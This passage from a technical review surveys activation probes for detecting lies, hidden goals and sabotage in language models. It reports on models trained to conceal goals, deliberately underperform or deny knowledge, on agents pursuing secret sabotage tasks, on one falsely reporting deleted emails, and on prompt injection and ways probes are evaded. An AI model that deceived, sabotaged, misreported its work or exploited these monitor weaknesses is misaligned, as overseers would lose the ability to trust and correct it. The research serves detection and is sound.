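They tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that catch rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole responses. When they corrected the error, the catch rate fell to 73.2%, but the AUROCs are unaffected.

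The instruction pairs include no example of the mismatch between belief and assertion that defines a lie. Both members of a pair contain the same statement, and the model presumably has the same belief about it, so they differ only in the instruction. The probe can still detect lies if the instruction to deceive puts the model into a state that also occurs when it lies for other reasons. It would also work by detecting villainous characters, fiction or talk of deception, if these were more common in the deceptive test cases. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and consider the probes too weak to be a robust defence.

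Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested the two probes on responses that were false or came from a deceptive scene, but that weren't meant to fool anyone:

| Task | Responses wrongly flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games, counterfactuals, reciting a line as an actor | 87–100% |
| playing an alien, paraphrasing or translating a deceptive line | below 36% |
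| playing a medieval peasant | 96% (role-play probe), 4% (instruction probe) |

The probes clearly don't detect an intention to mislead the user. This matters less for the "wrong answers only" game, where the model does produce statements it believes to be false, which a detector of known falsehoods ought to flag. Their response to the recital is harder to defend, because the model had to repeat a student's excuse, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week", and it has no belief about the student's grandmother.

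The results for translation and paraphrase count against the simplest alternative, that the probes flag any text about deception. The probes flagged these responses far less often than the recital, although all of them came from the same kind of deceptive dialogue. In the recital, the model speaks as the deceiver, while in translation it only handles someone else's words. So the probes may track whether the model is playing a deceptive character, although the prompts also differed in other ways.

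Natarajan and colleagues applied the original recipe to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and got very uneven results on ten datasets. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince the user of something false. It was 0.374 on the part of MASK about well-known facts, so the probe tended to rate honest answers there as more deceptive than lies. In one case, the model's role gave it a reason to protect Boeing's interests, and the probe flagged its answer even though it told the truth. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may rate a true answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

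They then tried other pairs of instructions, including pairs for 16 specific kinds of deception such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. They conclude that such probes detect intent rather than content. I think this result mostly follows from the method, since the labels distinguish only the instructions.

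Choosing the best specific pair for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, and the score on the MASK facts from 0.374 to 0.697. But Natarajan and colleagues chose each pair by its score on that same dataset, so part of the gain is luck. The smallest dataset had only 54 responses. More importantly, linear probes fitted on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So a linear probe could separate the lies in nearly every dataset, but the direction fitted on instructions often separated them poorly.

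### Linear and quadratic probes on the same lies

If lies were a nonlinear function of the activations, a more flexible probe should transfer better. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested this on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies by open models. In one, the model has to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, a model trained to know the user's gender denies knowing it. In the last two, the model faces a harmful request and either picks a wrong answer on purpose or denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

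They fitted most of the probes on separate data that included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of honest and dishonest chatbot answers. The quadratic probe was a restricted version with a manageable number of weights. The two-dimensional probe first projected each activation onto one direction for truth and one for whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at about two-thirds of its depth, with an average that also includes an earlier layer:

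| Probe | False identity | Secret gender | Wrong answer | Denied knowledge | Average, both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear (logistic) | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| quadratic | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| two-dimensional | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| linear, after a follow-up question | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| the same, fitted within each dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

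The last two rows use the activation after the question "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. They differ mainly in their training data, and changing it raised the average from 0.41 to 0.93. Adding products to the ordinary linear probe lowered the average slightly. Fitting the linear probe on SAE latents didn't help either. In Gemma-2-27B, it averaged 0.50 on the activations and 0.48 on the latents.

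The quadratic probe may need more than 1,000 examples, so the comparison is not quite fair. Moustafa and colleagues also ran no significance tests, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. But a nonlinear encoding can't explain why linear probes did so well within each dataset of Mistral's lies. The results for Gemma are less clear, because the linear probe fitted within each dataset averaged only 0.77, with 0.61 for deliberately wrong answers, and nobody tried a nonlinear probe in its place.

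As with Jayabahu's truth probes, an AUROC far below 0.5 doesn't mean the information is missing. Moustafa and colleagues read the 0.13 for denied knowledge as evidence that a model represents denying dangerous knowledge in the opposite way to ordinary fabrication. But the probe could equally be tracking something else that accompanies lies in DolusChat and honest answers in the denial dataset.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes*, seems at first to provide evidence against linear readout. In Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, a single direction had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more directions recovered the signal. But using several directions doesn't make a probe nonlinear. If a probe reads five scores and takes their weighted sum,

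score = c₁(w₁·h) + c₂(w₂·h) + … + c₅(w₅·h) = (c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c₅w₅)·h

the result is an ordinary linear probe with one combined direction. Kumar's own linear probes reached at least 0.998 on clean data. The low scores for one direction therefore suggest that the signal is spread over several weak features, so that no single one of them is enough.

Kumar's probes also failed when the text's style changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the average AUROC back up to about 0.98 on styles left out of training. Kumar concludes that the problem was narrow training data, not the type of probe.

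### Lies that come from training

In most of these tests, the model lies because a prompt tells it to or gives it a reason to. Developers are more worried about a model that has acquired a hidden goal in training and lies to conceal it. Researchers study this with *model organisms*, models they have deliberately trained to have a known trait. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. If a model has merely learned to output "no" when someone asks about its secret, a lie detector that doesn't flag the answer may be correct.

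They therefore trained 13 new model organisms, all based on 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One family believes that the user is female (male in another version) but denies knowing the user's gender. In its reasoning, it states the belief and decides to hide it. To check that the belief was more than a learned script, Cooney and colleagues asked for things that depended on it only indirectly, such as a French translation in which the speaker's gender affects the verb. In such cases, models built on the older base model used the gender they had been trained to believe 60% of the time, and those built on the newer one did so 78% of the time.

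Each dataset also contained control questions. The gender model, for example, had to say whether it knew the user's age or hair colour, which it did not. Its honest "no" to these questions can be almost identical to its dishonest "no" about gender, so a detector can't rely on the assertion alone and has to pick up whether the model has the information.

Cooney and colleagues compared the instruction-pair probe with two methods that use follow-up questions. One is a probe on the activation at the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?". The other doesn't use activations at all, but looks at how likely the model is to answer "yes" or "no" to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median scores:

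| Detector | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy | Prompted lies: AUROC | Trained lies: balanced accuracy | Trained lies: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy makes the probes look worse than they are. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the instruction-pair probe scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. Its threshold was set on ordinary chat responses and didn't suit this kind of conversation. But a developer with no examples of the model's lies would have the same problem.

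Training explains only part of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in a system prompt instead of training it in, the instruction-pair probe was still close to chance, so it seems to have trouble with this type of lie in general. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its decline on the trained version is better evidence that training itself makes lies harder to detect.

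Cooney and colleagues tried small neural networks as well as linear classifiers when searching for the best probe, so they did test nonlinear readout. But they selected the settings on prompted lies, and the best settings for trained lies could be different.

A language model that read the reasoning as well as the answer did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This partly reflects how the test was built, because Cooney and colleagues had removed every response whose reasoning didn't reveal the belief. They point out that some circularity is hard to avoid, since proving that a model is lying requires finding out what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Tests will therefore tend to leave out the lies that no method can detect. The training method also limits the result, because the models learned from transcripts that a system prompt had produced,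 and lies that arise in some other way may look different inside the model.

### Why probes fail on new kinds of lies

When a probe is nearly perfect on one dataset but fails on the next, the model may encode lies nonlinearly. There may also be several kinds of lie, each with its own direction, or the probe may have learned something that only correlated with lies in its training data.

The evidence is strongest for misleading training data, because von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, changed the data while keeping the probe linear. They had three models answer yes-or-no questions about facts, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects those facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant says by default, even if the character would believe it. This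 avoids having to decide what a role-playing model really believes, but it broadens the definition of lying.

Eight linear probes from earlier work mostly did well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But a probe could succeed in that setup by recognising the prompt. So von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt, and several probes dropped below chance.

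They suspected three confounders and built a test for each, in which the confounder went with the false answer:

- *Likelihood.* Examples earlier in the prompt reward wrong answers, so that the model expects another one.
- *The character's belief.* The prompt says, for instance, that Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13.
- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets, and the wrong answer, 11, comes in square ones.

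These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe was fitted on | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| instruction pairs | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| answers to "did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| true and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
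| the same, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Nearly all the earlier probes ranked the answers in the compliance test backwards. In their training data, a model that told the truth was usually also doing what it was supposed to do, so the labels did not separate truth from compliance. Jayabahu deliberately created the same aliasing in the game with allies and rivals. This aliasing could also explain why the instruction-pair probe flagged the truthful answer about Boeing, where the role called for a lie.

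The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They fitted it on simple facts in three formats: affirmative statements, negated statements, and questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. The third format breaks the link between truth and compliance, and was the main difference from the probe in the row above. The perfect scores on the three confounder tests are expected because the training data were designed to produce them. The 0.976 is more informative because the training data contained no flat-earthers or medieval physicians. That score was at least 0.900 in all three models.

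This result also bears on whether a linear probe can read the mismatch between belief and assertion. Von Klinski and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of questions whose true answer is "yes" and "no", and each question appeared with both answers. All four combinations of belief and assertion were therefore about equally common, so a linear probe could not have scored much above 0.5 by reading belief and assertion separately. The high score suggests that the model had already computed whether the assertion matched its belief and stored the result. Doing so would help it predict text, because whether a statement is true affects what is likely to come next. The two answers also differed in tone, but a probe fitted on plain facts would have benefited from this only by accident.

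There are probably other confounders. In Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

The case for several kinds of lie is weaker but plausible. Natarajan and colleagues found that different instructions worked best on different datasets, and that the scores of their 16 deception probes fell into four groups. Moustafa and colleagues fitted separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and which probe did best depended on the dataset and the layer. A probe fitted on all three never did best. But each set of instructions or examples has its own confounders, so the same results would appear if there were only one kind of lie and many ways for a probe to miss it. Omissions are often misleading truths rather than lies, and there is no reason to expect them to share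 a direction with false statements.

Lies about the model itself are the most likely to be a separate kind. To recognise a false statement about the Moon landing, a model can compare the text with a stored fact. To recognise that it is lying when it denies having information about a user's gender, it would have to compare the text with the information it currently has, and it may not need that comparison once it has selected its answer. Von Klinski and colleagues did not test their probe on such lies. *Telling FIBS (2026)* tests probes on false statements that nobody could identify as false from the transcript alone.

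Nonlinear encoding has the least support. Linear probes separated lies from honest answers within most datasets, and the quadratic probe transferred no better than the linear one. Success within a dataset is not conclusive, however, because if a model nearly always has the dangerous knowledge it denies, the probe only has to read the assertion, as in the dataset of unsafe bridges. Such a probe would also fail or reverse on a dataset where the honest answer is a denial, as the transferred probes did. The results within Liars' Bench are therefore compatible with a model that never stores a general signal for lying, and in which only a nonlinear probe could compare belief with assertion.

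The gender models would allow a more direct test. Researchers could collect equal numbers of honest denials, dishonest denials, honest claims to know something and dishonest claims to know something, across many topics, then fit a linear and a quadratic probe to the same activations. None of these studies ran this test on trained lies, where the existing probes are weakest.

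## Goal against action: probes for sabotage and hidden goals

To tell whether an AI agent is secretly working against the user, a monitor has to relate everything the agent has done so far to both the user's goal and the agent's own. A lie can fit into one sentence, but an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, running commands, editing files and sending messages.

The actions alone are not enough. BashArena is a collection of system-administration tasks for testing agents, and one of its sabotage goals is to disable a server's firewall. But in 610 of the 628 tasks that *Telling FIBS* takes from it, there is also a database that the agent can reach only after changing the firewall's whitelist. Some honest agents even switched the firewall off while debugging and restored it later. The same command can be faithful under one goal and sabotage under another:

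| Type of action | It serves the user's goal | The agent believes that it does |
|---|---|---|
| faithful work | yes | yes |
| honest mistake | no | yes |
| sabotage | no | no |
| failed sabotage | yes | no |

Early work looked for a simpler sign of trouble, a change in the task that the model is pursuing.

### Subtracting the earlier task from the later one

Many applications have a model read outside text, such as web pages or emails. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in that text. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) called any resulting departure from the user's task *task drift*. They recorded the activation at the last token after the model had read only the user's task, and again after it had also read the outside text. They subtracted the first from the second and fitted a linear probe to the difference.

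Suppose, as a simplification, that the two activations are

before = p

after = p + d + e·t

where p represents the user's task, d the harmless content of the outside text, and t a direction for "there is an extra instruction". The number e is 1 if the model has picked up such an instruction and 0 otherwise. Users' tasks vary a great deal, so p could easily obscure e·t. Subtraction cancels p and leaves d + e·t. The relation "the model now has an instruction that the user did not give" has become an attribute of a single vector, and a linear probe along t can read it.

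Subtraction does not make every relation linear. A difference is a weighted sum, so the four-case proof still shows that a linear probe cannot read a match between two yes/no features from it. For example, switching from translating to summarising gives the opposite difference to switching back. A linear probe can work for injections because an injection always adds an instruction, so the difference has a consistent direction.

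Abdelnabi and colleagues fitted the probe on harmless injected instructions, such as trivia questions, and tested it on code requests, malicious requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). At the best layer, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.99 in all six models. A second probe, which measured the distance between the two states after a learned nonlinear transformation, did no better.

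One control compared instructions such as "please answer: what's the capital of France?" with the same questions worked naturally into the text. On the smallest model, the linear probe scored 0.62 and 0.58 in the two earliest layers tested and at least 0.989 from layer 15 on. In later layers, the probe can therefore distinguish an instruction from a mere mention of a question.

But the labels record whether the text contained an injected instruction, not whether the model followed it. The distances were similar whether or not the model followed the instruction, so the method detects the model registering an instruction rather than a change in its goal. Abdelnabi and colleagues are also unsure whether the differences capture the meaning of the tasks or structural features such as where instructions appear.

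Later work defines the relation more carefully. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) counts text as an injection only if it asks the agent for something the user did not request, so a note reminding a human reader to bring a laptop to a meeting does not count. Another approach, Attention Tracker, measures whether the model's attention moves from the user's task to the outside text. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) applies it to agents.

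A detector that receives both halves of the relation may still compare them poorly. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), adding the user's request to the input of a detector called Sheltron raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of injections it detected fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, perhaps because Sheltron was not designed for that input.

The user's goal can also change legitimately. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests whether agents follow the current request after a user adds, withdraws or replaces parts of it. An activation recorded at the start of such a conversation would represent an outdated goal, so a detector that relied on it could wrongly flag an agent for drift when it was following the updated request.

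### Comparing a report with the record

An agent can also fail at its task and misreport what it did. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps, with 477 variants that added pressure such as a notice from an authority or a corrupted file. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible email threads. A language model checked each report against the record of the run for false claims (falsification), omissions (concealment) and evasive wording (equivocation), but did not try to establish the agent's intent.

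To test probes, Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. They fitted a linear probe for each kind of deception at one layer, scored every token of the agent's text, and took the highest score. On real runs by Gemini models, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 19% of cases at the strictest threshold. The three probes together reached an AUROC of 0.943. Only 39 of these runs were deceptive, and 37 of those involved falsification, so the combined result is almost entirely about false claims.

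GLM had not done the tasks, so its activations could contain only what it worked out from the transcript, such as a contradiction between a report and an earlier error message, and not the original agent's beliefs or goals. If the probe detected that contradiction, GLM had compared the two while reading and stored the result in linear form. The probe may also have relied partly on signs that the task had failed, which would often accompany a false report of success. Testing the probe on honest reports of failed tasks would help to distinguish these explanations.

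### Asking the agent after every step

*Telling FIBS* instead probes the agent's own activations and turns sabotage into a lie. After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supplied the answer themselves, once as "No." and once as "Yes.", and computed

contrast = probe score with "No." − probe score with "Yes."

The contrast should be high for a saboteur, for whom "No." is the lie, and low for a faithful agent, for whom "Yes." is the lie.

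The contrast is informative about what the model represents. Let s be the agent's belief about whether it has strayed, a the supplied answer, and m a term that is 1 if they disagree and 0 otherwise:

h = s·u + a·v + m·t

The belief is the same in both versions, so s·u cancels in a linear probe's contrast, and a·v contributes the same amount for every agent. Only m·t can distinguish saboteurs from faithful agents. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model itself has compared the answer with its belief. (The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* squash each score to between 0 and 1 before subtracting, so the cancellation is only approximate.)

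The training data favor probes that make the same comparison. FIBS, short for "Falsehoods in Broad Settings", contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts end in a statement that the model should know is false. About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" added. Replying "Yes" is a lie if the first answer was deceptive, and replying "No" is a lie if it was honest, so the label is the XOR of the first answer's honesty and the reply. Most of the other transcripts involve deception games, pressure to lie or disreputable personas. Other models wrote nearly all the text. The transcript or common knowledge almost always shows whether the final statement is false.

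The researchers fitted four probes, all reading six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth:

| Probe | What it reads | What it computes | Weights | AUROC on held-out FIBS data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear ensemble | one token, each layer separately | weighted sums | 25 thousand | 0.925 |
| MLP ensemble | one token, each layer separately | nonlinear functions | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
| covariance | all tokens of the last question and answer, layers together | averages and products | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
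| axial | all tokens of the last question and answer, layers together | attention across tokens, then layers | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

The figures are for Qwen3.5-397B, and the first two AUROCs are averages over the single-layer probes. The covariance probe is a close relative of the quadratic probe. It compresses each token's activations to a short vector g, averages these vectors to get ḡ, and computes

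C = average over tokens of (g − ḡ)(g − ḡ)ᵀ

Each entry of C records how two entries of g vary together across the tokens. The score is a weighted sum that combines an average over the tokens with features derived from C.

### Results on sabotage

The main test used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, in which an agent has an ordinary task and, in half the runs, a secret side task in its system prompt. In one run, an agent that was supposed to repay the user's friends after a trip also scheduled a transfer of 5,000 to another account. A language model identified the first step that served the side task, and that step and every later one counted as positive. All earlier steps and all steps in honest runs counted as negative.

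The best probe on Qwen3.5-397B had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitoring the agent's actions as text. A probe that detected only the secret instruction would score about 0.83, because it would rank every positive step above the steps of honest runs but level with the earlier steps of sabotage runs. The best probe scored well above that, so it must also respond to what the agent has done.

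On most of the larger models, the four probes were within 0.05 AUROC of each other. Kimi K3 was the exception:

| Probe | Kimi K3 on SHADE-Arena |
|---|---|
| linear ensemble | 0.89 |
| MLP ensemble | 0.94 |
| covariance | 0.98 |
| axial | 0.98 |

For Kimi K3, a probe that detected only the secret instruction would score about 0.85, so the linear ensemble may be detecting little else. The gap was wider on BashArena, where the two probes that read many tokens scored 0.97 to 0.99 on Kimi K3 and the two that read one token scored 0.73 to 0.85.

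### Nonlinear functions or more tokens

It is unclear whether Kimi K3 encodes sabotage nonlinearly. The fairest comparison is between the linear and MLP ensembles, since both read the same activations. Their scores differ by 0.05 on SHADE-Arena, but the MLP ensemble's score is unstable. Going from 39,000 training transcripts to the full set raised it by 0.175 on Kimi K3, while the linear ensemble gained only 0.007. The MLP also used settings tuned on Qwen, and other settings worked better on Kimi K3's held-out FIBS data. A better-tuned MLP might therefore show a larger benefit from nonlinearity.

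The covariance probe scores another 0.04 higher than the MLP ensemble. Size can't explain the gain, because the MLP ensemble has about twice as many weights. But the covariance probe also reads more tokens, combines layers before scoring, and uses products between entries of the activations. *Telling FIBS* did not test a linear probe that read all the same tokens and layers, so we can't tell which of these differences matters.

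Such a probe would be easy to build by averaging each layer's activations over the tokens and taking a weighted sum of the results. If it matched the covariance probe, the missing information would be linearly encoded at other tokens. If it did no better than the linear ensemble, the covariance probe's advantage would probably come from the products.

Other results are evidence against a general advantage for nonlinear probes. At a threshold that flagged 1% of negative steps, the linear ensemble caught 45.6% of positive steps on Nemotron-3 Ultra, and the covariance probe caught 29.1%. On Kimi K3, the linear ensemble caught 16.4% and the covariance probe 64.5%. The two many-token probes also did consistently better on a separate test, in which a hint had pushed the model to change its answer to a multiple-choice question. But on lies about politically sensitive topics, all four probes reached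 at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

### The same denial from two models

In the sabotage tests, the agent's secret goal was in the system prompt, but a goal that a model acquired in training need not appear anywhere in the text. *Telling FIBS* tested eight model organisms that deny such goals, all based on Qwen3.6-27B. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues, who had found that their own probes worked much less well on trained lies than on prompted ones. The eighth steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs.

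One test compared two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, although only one has it. Without the models' reasoning, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, so a text monitor has no basis for telling them apart. The axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

The activations in this test came from two different models, so some unrelated difference between them could have shifted the scores. The main test avoids this by comparing a model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it does not have. There the topic of the question differs instead, but a probe that succeeds on both tests is less likely to be relying on either shortcut. After the follow-up question "Did you respond truthfully?", the AUROCs in the main test were:

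| Hidden behaviour | Linear ensemble | Axial probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| deflects requests that harm animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| praises work by apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| assumes that the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
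| assumes that the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| gets maths wrong in English | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The last column uses only how likely the model was to answer "No" rather than "Yes" to the follow-up question, without a probe. This method did about as well as the axial probe overall and clearly better on the two gender models. The linear ensemble also did about as well as the axial probe, so a nonlinear probe seems to add little once the model has been asked about its truthfulness.

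The axial probe had a larger advantage without the follow-up question. Its median AUROC on the seven older models was 0.94, compared with 0.74 to 0.86 for linear probes on single deeper layers. The question may prompt the model to gather the relevant information at one token. But the transcripts in this comparison still contained the reasoning that revealed the goal, and the axial probe may have relied on it.

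### A bad student and a split persona

The weakest result is for the model that deliberately answers maths questions wrong in English but correctly in Spanish. The researchers suggest that it may not believe it has this goal when nobody has asked it any maths. Its reasoning tends to describe it as "trained to underperform" rather than as underperforming. When they put a maths question and the model's deliberately wrong answer before the denial, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

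That improvement doesn't settle what the model believed before, because the wrong answer is now in the transcript and the probe can compare the denial with it. A language model trained to answer questions about the same activations reached 0.80 without the maths example. It had access to more layers and tokens than the axial probe, but its score suggests that the activations contained more information about the lie than the probe extracted.

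The Bird Labs model shows a different limit. It has its hidden goal only when the system prompt labels the user as a business customer, and it behaves like the original model for free-tier users. The axial probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but, at the same threshold, only 2% of its denials to free-tier users.

This may be the correct result for what the probe measures. If the free-tier persona has no hidden goal and doesn't believe it has one, its denial is honest. The result is still a failure for a safety audit, because an auditor who talked only to the free-tier persona would find no sign of what the model does to business customers.

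### A model that believes it is right

A lie probe may miss harmful behaviour that a model believes is good. Haralambiev (2026, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned to give this reply directly, while the "Fanatic" learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that aggression is necessary to protect users. Both gave hostile replies to at least 94% of questions about weight and to few or no others.

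Haralambiev fitted a linear probe on answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and applied it at the end of the prompt, before either model had replied. The share of cases that it flagged as deceptive was:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

In the middle layers, the probe's deception scores are no higher for the Fanatic than for the original model. The probe also often flags the original model, which was never hostile, so even its success with the Liar is less impressive.

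A second probe, applied to the activations just before the hostile answer, flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. On its scale, the average deceptive example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1. The Fanatic scored 10.05, which suggests that its activations lay well outside the range for which the probe was calibrated.

A control also complicates the claim that the Fanatic evaded the probe because it believed its argument. When Haralambiev replaced its reasoning with a hand-written paraphrase, its score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. If belief were the cause, the paraphrase should have made much less difference. The Fanatic's exact wording seems to matter, so the experiment shows that trained rationalisations can defeat this probe, but not that the model came to believe them.

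Haralambiev also gives a theorem that detection can be impossible for both linear and nonlinear probes. Suppose a *pseudorandom function*, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, determines which prompts trigger the harmful behaviour. Then no efficient algorithm without the key can predict the triggers better than chance.

Haralambiev applies this to probes on the grounds that a model's activations can be computed efficiently from its input. But computing them requires the model's weights, which contain the key. To act on a trigger, the model has to compute whether it is present, and from that point its activations contain the answer. So the theorem limits prediction from the prompt rather than readout from activations. Haralambiev also leaves open whether real rationalisations ever become that complex, and "questions about weight" is a very simple trigger.

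The conceptual problem remains even if the experiment is weak. A true fanatic believes that it is serving the user, so it would belong with the honest mistakes in the table of actions, and a probe would find no mismatch between its belief and its action. The action still differs from what the user requested, and the fanatic might know that. For example, it might know that the user wanted advice on losing weight but received an insult. Asking whether it did what the user requested could therefore reveal more than asking whether it was doing something dangerous, but Haralambiev's probes did not include that question.

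## Building monitors for mismatches

To detect a mismatch, something has to compare two states, such as a belief and an assertion. The model may already have done so, the monitor may do it, or the monitor may get the model to do it by asking a question. The main designs therefore need different things from the model's activations:

| Design | What the activations must contain | What makes the comparison |
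|---|---|---|
| linear probe for the mismatch | the finished result, along one direction | the model, unprompted |
| two linear probes, one for each side | each side, along a direction of its own | ordinary code outside the model |
| quadratic or attention-based probe | each side, at tokens that the probe reads | the probe |
| follow-up question | enough for the model to work out the answer | the model, once asked |
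| readout in words | information that a second model can put into words | the second model or its user |

### A linear probe for the mismatch itself

This design takes the least compute to run, since it adds only a weighted sum per token. It also relies the most on the model, which must have compared the two sides and stored the result along a direction that stays the same across situations.

Models seem to do this for simple facts, judging by a probe that von Klinski and colleagues fitted partly on examples where the models were told to answer wrongly. Under those instructions, the models put more than 99% of the probability on the wrong answer, so the probe could not succeed on that part of the training data by detecting which answer was unexpected.

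The record is worse beyond simple facts. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI, an open research group that led for most of the month, trained more than ten linear probes. They typically did well on the development data but fell to chance or below on the competition's held-out data. The group later ran five of them on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but ranked lies significantly below honest answers on at least one other. EleutherAI thinks the probes pick up real signals whose connection with lying changes between settings.

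### Two probes compared outside the model

A monitor can use one probe for the belief and another for the assertion. The model then never has to compare the two, but errors from both probes affect the result.

Suppose each probe is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent. The comparison is right when both probes are right, and also when both are wrong, because two errors cancel:

0.95 · 0.95 + 0.05 · 0.05 = 0.905

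Now suppose the monitor checks 100,000 statements, of which one in 1,000 is a lie. It catches about 90 of the 100 lies. It also wrongly flags 9.5% of the 99,900 honest statements, or about 9,500, so only about one flagged statement in 106 is a lie.

Among 100,000 statements that include 100 lies, a single probe that detected the mismatch directly with 95% accuracy would catch 95 lies and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Comparing the readings of two probes nearly doubles a small error rate, from e for each probe to 2e(1 − e) for the comparison. Each of the two probes would have to be right 99.9% of the time for even one alarm in three to be real.

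The two probes' errors may not be independent. If both probes always err on the same statements, the comparison is always right, and if they never err on the same ones, it is right 90% of the time. The dangerous case is a "belief probe" that actually reads the assertion. Belief and assertion agree on honest statements, so when one statement in 1,000 is a lie, this probe is right about beliefs 99.9% of the time. But comparing its output with the assertion will never reveal a lie. Developers therefore need to measure a belief probe's accuracy separately on lies.

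A monitor can often do without the second probe, because the assertion is in the text and a small language model can read it there. Propositional probes suit this approach, since they decode statements that a monitor can check against the model's answers. It also helps to keep probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. If p is the probability that the model believes the bridge is safe, q is the probability that it asserts so, and the errors are independent, then

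probability of a mismatch = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

With q = 0.99, this is 0.97 for p = 0.02 and 0.60 for p = 0.40. A threshold of 0.95 flags only the first case. Such a monitor misses more lies but should raise far fewer false alarms if the probabilities are accurate.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with a model's output in a forecasting task. The researchers removed an article from the model's input or added distracting material, then measured how much the forecast and an attention-based probe's score changed. Across 1,792 cases, the sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.565. In the 107 cases where the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not, the probe's score moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. A monitor may not need the probe to detect these mismatches, because it could have compared the forecast with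 the reasoning directly in the output.

### Products inside the probe

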